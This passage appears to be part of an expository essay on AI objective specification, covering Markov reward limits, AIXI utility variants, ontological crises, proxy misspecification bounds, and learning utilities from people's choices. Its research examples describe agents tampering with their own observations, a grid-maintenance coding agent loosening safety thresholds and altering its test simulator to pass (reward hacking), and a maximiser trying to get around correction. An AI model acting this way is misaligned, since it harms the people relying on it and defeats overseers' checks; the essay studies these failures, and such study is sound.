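To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. So failures aren't confined to contrived examples, though a random set of policies is a poor guide to what people want. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The result depends on the environment,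 and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

In another, less troubling counterexample from the paper, a designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues' framework excludes this preference because both policies produce identical histories. Excluding it is reasonable if only outcomes matter, but a designer may also care what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

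A Markov reward also can't make a random policy the only optimal one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that policy maximises expected reward, then so does always playing rock.

### Does breaking an axiom count against the hypothesis?

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses such limits to argue that Sutton was wrong. Its examples include tasks with several objectives and tasks in which the agent should avoid risk. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals of this kind violate at least one of the five axioms. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a goal that violates an axiom is still reasonable.

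In some cases the independence axiom looks more reasonable than the goal. Suppose the clinic rejects any plan with more than a 0.5% chance of losing the records and chooses among the rest by expected utility, counting the loss as 0. Plan C scores 69.3 but carries a 1% risk, so the clinic chooses plan B, which scores 64. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the project goes ahead, and the manager must choose a plan before the toss. The risk from plan C falls to 0.5%, which is within the limit, so the manager chooses C, which scores 34.65 to B's 32. The axiom forbids this reversal with good reason, because if the project goes ahead, the manager must carry out a plan with a 1% risk, which the limit was meant to prevent.

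A manager who accepts no additional risk at all violates continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses such preferences with a reward of two numbers, where the second matters only if the first is tied. For this manager, the first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected utility of everything else. Plan A scores (0, 54), plan B (0, 64) and plan C (−0.01, 69.3), so B ranks highest. But C also ranks below doing nothing, which scores (0, 0), and would still do so if its risk were one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

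*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five of these axioms. Most designers do this without ever considering the axioms. One of the five is completeness, so the agent will treat any two histories as comparable even if the designer does not.

### Utilities over whole histories

A designer can avoid the limits of Markov reward by giving the agent a utility function over whole histories. Theorists have studied this approach using AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and initially gives simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is a theoretical benchmark that no computer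 can run exactly.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function over its history of actions and observations. They are motivated partly by safety, citing an argument that an agent maximising externally supplied rewards would seek power even at its creators' expense. They suggest that designers may want to specify an agent's goals directly.

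A history of observations contains only what the agent saw. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, an earlier proposal by Alex Mennen, describes how an agent that cares only about its inputs would tamper with them to observe good things. If the clinic's agent values seeing intact records on a screen, it values a false display as much as an accurate one.

Before the new agent can calculate expected utility, it must also handle hypotheses that predict only part of a history. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output predictions step by step. Some run forever without producing the next prediction, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If only two observations are possible, for example, it might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

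In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it no longer observes or acts. They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret it as meaning that the history continues but the hypothesis gives no information about how. Their agent considers every way of filling in the missing probability and values each policy by the worst of them.

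They illustrate the problem with a "perilous environment" that has two actions. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the environment produces no further observation or reward. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1. If a gap means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

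2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + ⋯) = 2/3

because the agent collects each reward only if it is still alive. It should choose action 1.

If a gap means ignorance, the worst case is milder, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1. The agent is sure to get at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The extra 1 at each step before the gap adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ⋯ = 1/3. Action 2 is now worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it. Another option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, which ignores the gap and makes action 2 worth 2.

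The table also includes a version of the environment in which both rewards are lower by 1.

| Treatment of the gap | Rewards of 1 and 2: action 1, action 2 | Rewards of 0 and 1: action 1, action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1, 4/3 | 0, 1/3 |
| Scaling up | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Lowering the rewards reverses the choice only if a gap means death. Death is worth 0 whatever the other rewards are, so lowering them makes staying alive less attractive. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can. The death and ignorance interpretations agree in the last column because the lowest possible reward there is 0, so the worst continuation is worth the same as death.

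The evidence doesn't clearly favour either interpretation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. The paper also concedes that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst. A planner still has to choose, because if its model of plan C predicts only the first month, the plan's score depends on what the planner assumes about the time after that.

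Utilities over whole histories need further restrictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button at any step t and receives 1 − 1/t for the first press. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. To exclude such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that as more of a history is fixed, the rest can change its utility less and less. The utility function must also be bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis cannot assign an expected utility to any policy if its utility function is unbounded.

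### From preferences to numbers

These theorems establish which preferences a reward can express, taking the preferences as given. For preferences that satisfy all five axioms, Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the rewards and discounts. It compares taking each possible step once, and twice in a row, with gambles between the best and worst of these short histories. If a step is worth 10 once and 19 twice, its discount is 0.9. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps.

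To use the algorithm, someone has to answer every comparison consistently and precisely. The clinic's manager may be unable to do this even for the loss of the records, and an agent that reads and writes text has too many possible steps for anyone to compare them all. Specifying a utility function over whole histories is even more demanding. In the note on AIXI, Wyeth doubts it would be easy to write one that is both safe and useful, and the paper doesn't attempt it.

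## Why a utility function is hard to write down

For some tasks, a utility function can be written in one line. In chess, for example, a designer can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one, and 0 to all others (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). A player protects the queen only because doing so helps win the game, so the designer doesn't need to assign the queen a separate value.

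The clinic's manager has a harder job because they must decide what the function takes as input, include everything that matters, and then supply either a very large number of judgements or a rule that replaces them.

### Observations and the world

A utility function for the clinic's agent could assign numbers to what the agent observes, such as the text on a screen, or to the actual state of the world. The first kind is easier to write because the programmer knows the format of the agent's inputs in advance.

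However, a function over observations must assign the same number to a false display of intact records as to an accurate one. Suppose the message "all records intact" has been right 99% of the time. If intact records are worth 70 and lost ones −1000, the message is worth 59.3 on average, like plan C, and a designer might sensibly assign it that number. If the agent then starts writing the message itself, and the message is right only half the time, its true average drops to −465, but the function still assigns it 59.3. No single number is right for every way the agent might behave. Using longer histories of observations helps, because a fake must stay consistent with more of them, but a capable agent may manage that too.

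A function over states of the world avoids this problem. An agent that values intact records gains nothing from a message it knows to be false. But the programmer has to describe "intact records" in terms of the agent's own model of the world, and the agent may later replace that model.

### When the agent's concepts change

When an agent replaces its model, its utility function may no longer apply to anything in the new one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave the utility function with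 nothing to apply to.

The same thing could happen at the clinic without any new physics. Suppose the programmer defined a patient record as a file on the clinic's server, and the new software assembles each record on request from several databases. Under the old definition, installing the software destroyed every record. That definition would also count files that no program can still open.

Utility functions defined over an agent's observations avoid the ontological crisis, because the possible input sequences stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc still finds these functions unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world.

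De Blanc proposes to translate the utility function instead. A map assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find the map, a program searches for translations in both directions that allow either model to be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

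De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as most people would expect.

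It helped that the agent could recognise the goal location. If the programmer had chosen the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. That is right if the programmer wanted the cell next to the right end, but not if they wanted the third cell from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old model, so the programmer never had to choose between them, and no map can determine which one to use in the new model.

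De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models whose inputs and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. A designer could instead forbid the agent to change its ontology, but the agent would then have to describe modern software in terms of files and would probably predict the software's behaviour badly.

### Missing features and wrong weights

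Even if the concepts stay fixed, the function may leave out something the manager cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent that knows only some of a person's goals and acts in a world with limited resources. Leaving out a goal does damage in that setting because the goals compete for the same resources.

Suppose the clinic has 100 staff hours a week for its records, and that x hours entering new records and y hours checking old ones are together worth 10√x + 10√y. Staff now spend 20 hours on entry and 60 on checking, and the other 20 are wasted, for a total value of about 122. A planner whose utility function covers only entry first moves the wasted hours to entry, which raises the total to about 141. A trial that stopped there would show only this improvement. If the planner keeps running, it moves hours from checking to entry until nobody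 checks anything, and the total falls to 100, below the original 122.

Adding the missing feature may not be enough, because a proxy can include every feature and still oversimplify how they combine. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses when maximising a proxy utility is harmful, and objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit features. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every feature. Call a combination of features efficient if raising one feature always means lowering another. Rewarding every feature guarantees that the agent chooses an efficient combination, but it may be a bad one. They prove that, if the possible combinations are bounded, then for every efficient combination there is some function that rewards every feature and ranks that combination highest.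 In the clinic, the function 2x + y includes both tasks, yet maximising it puts all 100 hours into entry. In their own example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serves as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

A function can also agree closely with people's values on most outcomes and still be unsafe to maximise. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If a function matches the first three values but assigns 1.0 to the crash, a planner that maximises it will choose the crash. With 20 switches, a single error of this kind among about a million settings would have the same effect. They also prove that in continuous worlds, however strict the test of average agreement, some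 function passes it and has its maximum at the worst possible state. They acknowledge that the function in their proof isn't very natural, and that they have shown only that such functions exist. It is not known how often training would produce one.

A more natural mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end, as designers often do to speed up learning. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case with three situations. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary situation, worth 0. Occasionally it reaches a means, worth −1. One more step leads to the goal, worth a large amount M, and the agent then returns to the start. If M is 100 and the ordinary situation lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

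If the designer gives the means a reward of 5, a full cycle earns 105 under this function, or about 1.03 per step, whereas staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. An installer could make the same mistake by taking the clinic's system offline for a backup and never restoring it, because backing up earns points. Many tasks will be less sensitive to this error, because the example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a means where it can stay indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues show that the same confusion can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices.

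### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer who notices one of these errors can usually correct it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum amount of correction, in bits, needed before the function is safe to maximise.

In this model, a true reward function r* gives every complete outcome a number between −1 and 1. Because it scores whole outcomes, it serves as a utility function. The designer supplies a proxy, r̂, as code, written principles or data about people's choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

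One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy utility function counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count. It also alters the simulator so the software keeps passing. The designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but can't list every such trick in advance.

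The model uses two reference values to define what counts as catastrophic. One is V₀, the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is V̄, the best average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about r*. Such an agent rearranges the world to serve an arbitrary goal, so V̄ is typically much lower than V₀. The standard deviation of the true reward in this second case is σ̄. The designer sets a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and any average true reward below it is catastrophic.

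The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let p_att be the figure for the most attainable outcome of all. Under assumptions discussed below, the agent can reach the safety threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(Bern(V†), Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

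The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. A message of fixed length k cannot convey more than k bits, so the right side is also a minimum length for whatever the designer supplies. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two success rates:

KL(Bern(a), Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

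It measures, roughly, how much information it takes to raise the success rate of a blind choice from b to a.

The two terms multiply because the designer has to write a list of contingencies. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know which ones the agent will be able to reach. The first safe outcome on the list may be impossible, so the designer has to add a second choice, a third and so on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million entries before it finds one it can reach, and each entry takes some information to choose.

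Marklund and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a simple case. They sort the outcomes at random into 1/p_att groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and nobody knows in advance which one. For the agent to succeed at least half the time, the outcome the proxy ranks highest within a group must be safe for at least half the groups, on average. The KL term is the minimum information per group, and multiplying it by the number of groups gives the bound.

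With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Equivalent in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits | A short paragraph |
| One in a million | 4 million bits | A novel |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | A million novels |

The strength of the result depends on attainability, because the other term changes slowly. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were a thousand times smaller, the KL term would rise only from 4 bits to 9. A clinic could commission instructions as long as a novel, but no one could write a million novels' worth.

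The paper's own estimate is much larger. It suggests that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. A list that long is plausible if an outcome includes every log entry and every user's request. Terabytes per outcome is hard to justify, because the KL term depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. For the KL term to reach a terabyte with V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

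### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about any other. Under this assumption, a designer who explained that losing 1,000 patient records is bad would have to explain separately that losing 1,001 is bad. But people's preferences follow regular patterns, and any useful reward model relies on them.

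Marklund and colleagues reply with a second theorem, which divides the outcomes into known cells. Rewards are the same within each cell and independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p_att now refers to the most attainable cell. They argue that grouping outcomes this way does not necessarily help. If the environment is deterministic, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, then reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching any one outcome in it.

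The bound depends heavily on that condition. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that the agent can reach at least one of them is about 63%, and if this is the most attainable cell, the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6 bits. Real cases lie between these extremes. An agent that cannot save the records in one order can often save them in another, so "all records saved" should be much easier to attain than any exact sequence of events that achieves it.

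One easily attained cell is enough to weaken the bound, because p_att refers to the most attainable cell. In almost any environment, an agent can leave things alone. If all the outcomes in which it does so were about equally good, the theorem would require only about 4 bits. Those outcomes differ in value because the rest of the world keeps changing. But an instruction to do nothing is short and would usually keep an agent above the safety threshold, so the theorem's large numbers cannot apply where such an instruction works. Those numbers are more convincing for agents that must accomplish something, although the theorem requires only that performance stay above V†.

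The theorem also assumes that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what is desirable. But people arrange the world to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want. An agent that finds carefully labelled records in a locked clinic can infer that somebody wants to keep them, without the designer having to specify this.

Finally, the designer must specify the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the designer could wait until the attainable outcomes were known, one safe entry would be enough and the factor 1/p_att would disappear. The clinic's planner, for example, needs the manager's rating of lost records only once it has found a plan that might lose them. Marklund and colleagues therefore recommend that agents keep learning preferences after deployment by asking questions, receiving feedback and observing people. This works only if the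 agent accepts the new information, and Cross and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise utility might try to get around a correction.

The paper states that its results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but its conclusion qualifies this claim. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and the frozen model doesn't explicitly maximise any objective once people are using it. The paper leaves open whether such a model might still behave as if it did.

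In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the stronger claim that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Young argues that harm is external to the specification, so the specification must lack some information about it. But the rules of chess are external to a chess program, and a short program captures them completely. Young's proof sketch assumes the gap it sets out to prove, whereas Marklund and colleagues' bound at least identifies quantities that the difficulty depends on.

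### Stopping short of the maximum

The bound applies to an agent that maximises its proxy without limit. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that optimises only a little. The agent starts from a uniform choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then gives more weight to policies with high proxy reward, but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The probability of each policy becomes proportional to

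e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence.

Suppose the clinic can't tell whether plan A or plan B is better and would otherwise toss a coin. Their true scores are 54 and 64, so a coin toss gives an average score of 59. If the proxy scores B one point higher and λ is 0.2, the probability of choosing B rises to 55% and the average score to 59.5.

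The theorem shows that this kind of improvement is possible with any positive amount of information, as long as the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to the scaled-down true reward plus random noise. Because the noise is unrelated to the true reward, slightly favoring policies that score high on the proxy increases the true reward on average.

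This means a designer who cannot write a function that is safe for a maximiser may still be able to write a useful one. But the theorem shows only that some suitable proxy and some λ exist, not how small λ must be. To find that out, the designer would have to measure true reward, and a designer who could do so well enough would hardly need the proxy.

### Measuring a catastrophe

The March paper measures catastrophe against V̄, the result of maximising an unrelated goal. In November the same authors abandoned that comparison because its meaning depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is far from obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference values.

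The baseline value, V^∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. More exactly, the sequence is independent of the true reward and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program describes. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

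V ≤ η × V^⊥ + (1 − η) × V^∅

When η is 0, this covers anything no better than leaving the agent switched off. When η is 1, the agent has undone everything that made the starting situation better than an arbitrary one.

One example uses a 48 by 48 grid, where reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. People have already moved the state close to the good square and continue to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from further human effort. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to either square is as likely to be near the bad one as the good one. An agent that achieves 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

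The grid doesn't show why such a loss should count as a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues turn to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. By their count, a program of 12 symbols can fill the world with random blocks. A program that short cannot describe a park or a fine building, so whatever simple distribution it produces, the city will be gone. It also cannot describe what the player would hate most, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far better than the worst case, which fits the concern that an agent will destroy things through indifference rather than malice. The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though they consider such languages pathological.

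The definition uses average performance, so a plan can count as beneficial even if it might cause a catastrophe. Plan C, for example, has a 1% chance of destroying every record, but it counts as beneficial because it scores 59.3, well above the clinic's baseline of 0.

The November paper also explains uncertainty about one's own reward function, which it distinguishes from empirical uncertainty, or ignorance of facts about the world. This specification uncertainty remains when the designer knows all the relevant facts but hasn't yet written down what they want. Before starting, the designer can't tell which program will express their preferences, so they assign some probability to many candidates. The manager who hasn't decided between −400 and −1000 for the loss of the records has this kind of uncertainty.

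Marklund and colleagues assume that a person with enough time could finish specifying the reward function, and that all uncertainty about the true reward comes from not having done so yet. Under that assumption, the only difficulty is the amount of work. But if the manager could reflect indefinitely and still not settle between a 4% and a 5% risk, there would be no single true reward function for the proxy to contain information about.

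## Learning utilities from people's choices

A designer who cannot write a utility function can try to learn one from the people whose preferences count. An analyst can ask them about gambles, raters can compare pairs of outcomes, or a program can observe what people do. Comparisons are the easiest to collect, and language model developers rely on them heavily, but they contain little information about how bad the worst outcomes are.

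### Asking about gambles

The most direct method is the standard gamble, the kind of question described earlier, in which an analyst varies the odds of a gamble until the person is indifferent between it and a certain outcome. If the clinic's manager is indifferent between a certain 70 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability p and otherwise loses the patient records, then 70 = 100p + (1 − p) × D, where D is the utility of that loss. This gives

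D = 100 − 30 / (1 − p)

An answer of 0.97 implies that D is −900, which favours plan B, while 0.94 implies −400, which favours plan C. An answer of 0.99 implies −2900 and 0.999 implies −29,900, so a small error in the answer changes the estimate more as the disaster gets worse. This makes the method least precise for the outcomes that a planner most needs to avoid.

Health economists use the standard gamble to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and many countries compare treatments by their cost per QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. In an example from *Standard gamble* (2016), a guide by the health-economics consultancy YHEC, a person chooses between living ten years with an illness and taking a gamble that leads to either ten healthy years or immediate death. If the person is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75%, a year with the illness has a utility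 of 0.75, and ten such years are worth 7.5 QALYs.

YHEC notes that respondents have to interpret complex probabilities and that the method assumes they have no bias towards guaranteed outcomes. A manager drawn to the guaranteed 70 will demand a higher p, which makes losing the records look worse than the manager thinks it is.

Evidence suggests that the answers depend on the method. If people's preferences satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, an analyst could replace the certain option in a standard gamble with a second gamble and still get the same utilities. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, tried this and got different utilities. Brazier compared two variants of the standard gamble and found significantly different results. The order of the questions also seemed to matter, and respondents'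 explanations suggested that the method had influenced their answers.

Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, remove one source of error by keeping the odds the same in both options. Suppose a server may fail during an upgrade. Contract 1 saves every record if the server fails, while contract 2 loses some records but costs less if the server works. The analyst raises the number of lost records until the manager is indifferent, say at 50. The analyst then starts again with 50 lost records under contract 1, and the manager is indifferent when contract 2 loses 80. Both times, the extra loss offsets the same saving at the same odds. Losing the next 30 records is therefore as bad as losing the first 50, however likely the manager thinks the server is to fail. The method takes a few more questions than the standard gamble,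 and it needs outcomes that come in degrees.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to name a probability. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out a research programme based on learning a reward function from users' feedback. They assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

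The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for reward models. It predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to another from the gap between the answers' scores. A program fits the scores by minimizing a total penalty, to which each recorded choice adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For example, if answer y scores one point more than z, the model gives y a 73% chance of being chosen, so the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose y and 1.31 if the rater chose z. If raters choose y over z 90% of the time, the best gap between the scores is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

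The size of the gap between two scores therefore depends on how often raters disagree. If they all choose y, the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on large scores, but the penalty then partly determines the gap.

Comparisons between outcomes that are certain therefore can't settle the choice between plans B and C. Nearly everyone prefers a stalled project, worth 10, to losing all the records, whether the loss is worth −400 or −1000. Suppose raters are so careless that they pick the worse of two outcomes 27% of the time when the outcomes are 10 points apart on the manager's scale. By the formula, they would still choose a loss worth −400 over the stalled project only about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. They would choose a loss worth −1000 even less often, but no data set is large enough to show the difference.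 A single choice between plans B and C is more informative because it involves risk. A careful manager who picks C must value the loss above −530.

Scores based on near-certain choices are also unstable, because a small change in a probability near 0% or 100% requires a large change in score. For example, moving from 98% to 99.9% adds about three points to the difference in scores. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), the training data give a 99% chance of preferring X to Y and a 2% chance of preferring Y to Z. Two models that learn the first figure with errors of about 1% can then predict chances of about 96% and 50% of preferring X to Z.

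Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a more general limit on learning from comparisons between answers to the same question. Suppose one language model gives safer medical advice and another gives better-written answers about history. Two developers can agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any training algorithm that uses only those comparisons must select the same model for both, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

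They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, raters also chose between pairs of whole models whose answers differed on only three questions. Training on the payments favoured the model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

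Ordinary chatbot training gave a smaller improvement. The two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often on new data, 51.6% of the time for training on payments and 51.1% for the other method. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the rater's payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so training on payments helped mainly where raters would pay more for the answer they preferred. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. That assumption is reasonable for a better chatbot answer, but Bernoulli's pauper shows why it fails for large sums, such as a price for losing every patient record.

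### Inferring utilities from behaviour

People's behaviour is an appealing source of evidence about their preferences because they produce it anyway. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from what an agent does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. An article in The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, gives the trivial case in which every reward is zero, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a function that makes the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, which excludes the trivial case but is only a heuristic.

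If someone always chooses optimally, observing more of their choices reveals more about their utilities. If the manager picks plan B, losing the records could be worth anything below −530. If the vendor then halves the risk of plan C and the manager switches to C, the loss must be worth between −1130 and −530. With enough choices in different circumstances, an observer could narrow the range as far as necessary.

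But people make mistakes, so even complete knowledge of their behaviour isn't enough to determine what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour as the result of a reward function and a decision procedure that turns it into actions. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the procedure freely. The manager who picks plan B may value the records and choose well, may want the exact opposite and always pick the plan they want least, or may have no preferences and pick B out of habit.

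Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the preferences and the decision procedure adds only a short instruction, so the perverse manager is about as simple to describe as the sensible one. The habitual manager is simpler still, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the habit explanation adds little to that. A realistic explanation also has to specify which choices were mistakes and by how much. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

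The argument that realistic explanations are longer is informal, and all the results about simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Still, the example of the perverse manager is enough to show the problem, because a planner that adopted those preferences would try to destroy the records. Asking the manager doesn't completely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that it is sincere and well considered.

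People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a program would need similar ones.

### Combining many raters

Reward models usually learn from many raters, without any record of who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all its rivals.

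One paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the information is worth including. But 80% of users prefer an answer that omits it, so a model trained on their choices learns to leave it out. The average assumes that utility is measured in the same unit for every user, and users' choices don't provide such a unit.

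The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average would. This is bad for the low-income students, but it can also stop a few fanatics from determining the result. Raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the same rule. If the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every option, the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to recover the average.

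Their alternative gives each option a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters disagree. They tested it on a public data set in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no label showing which. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and only 53% for both together. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data was missing information.

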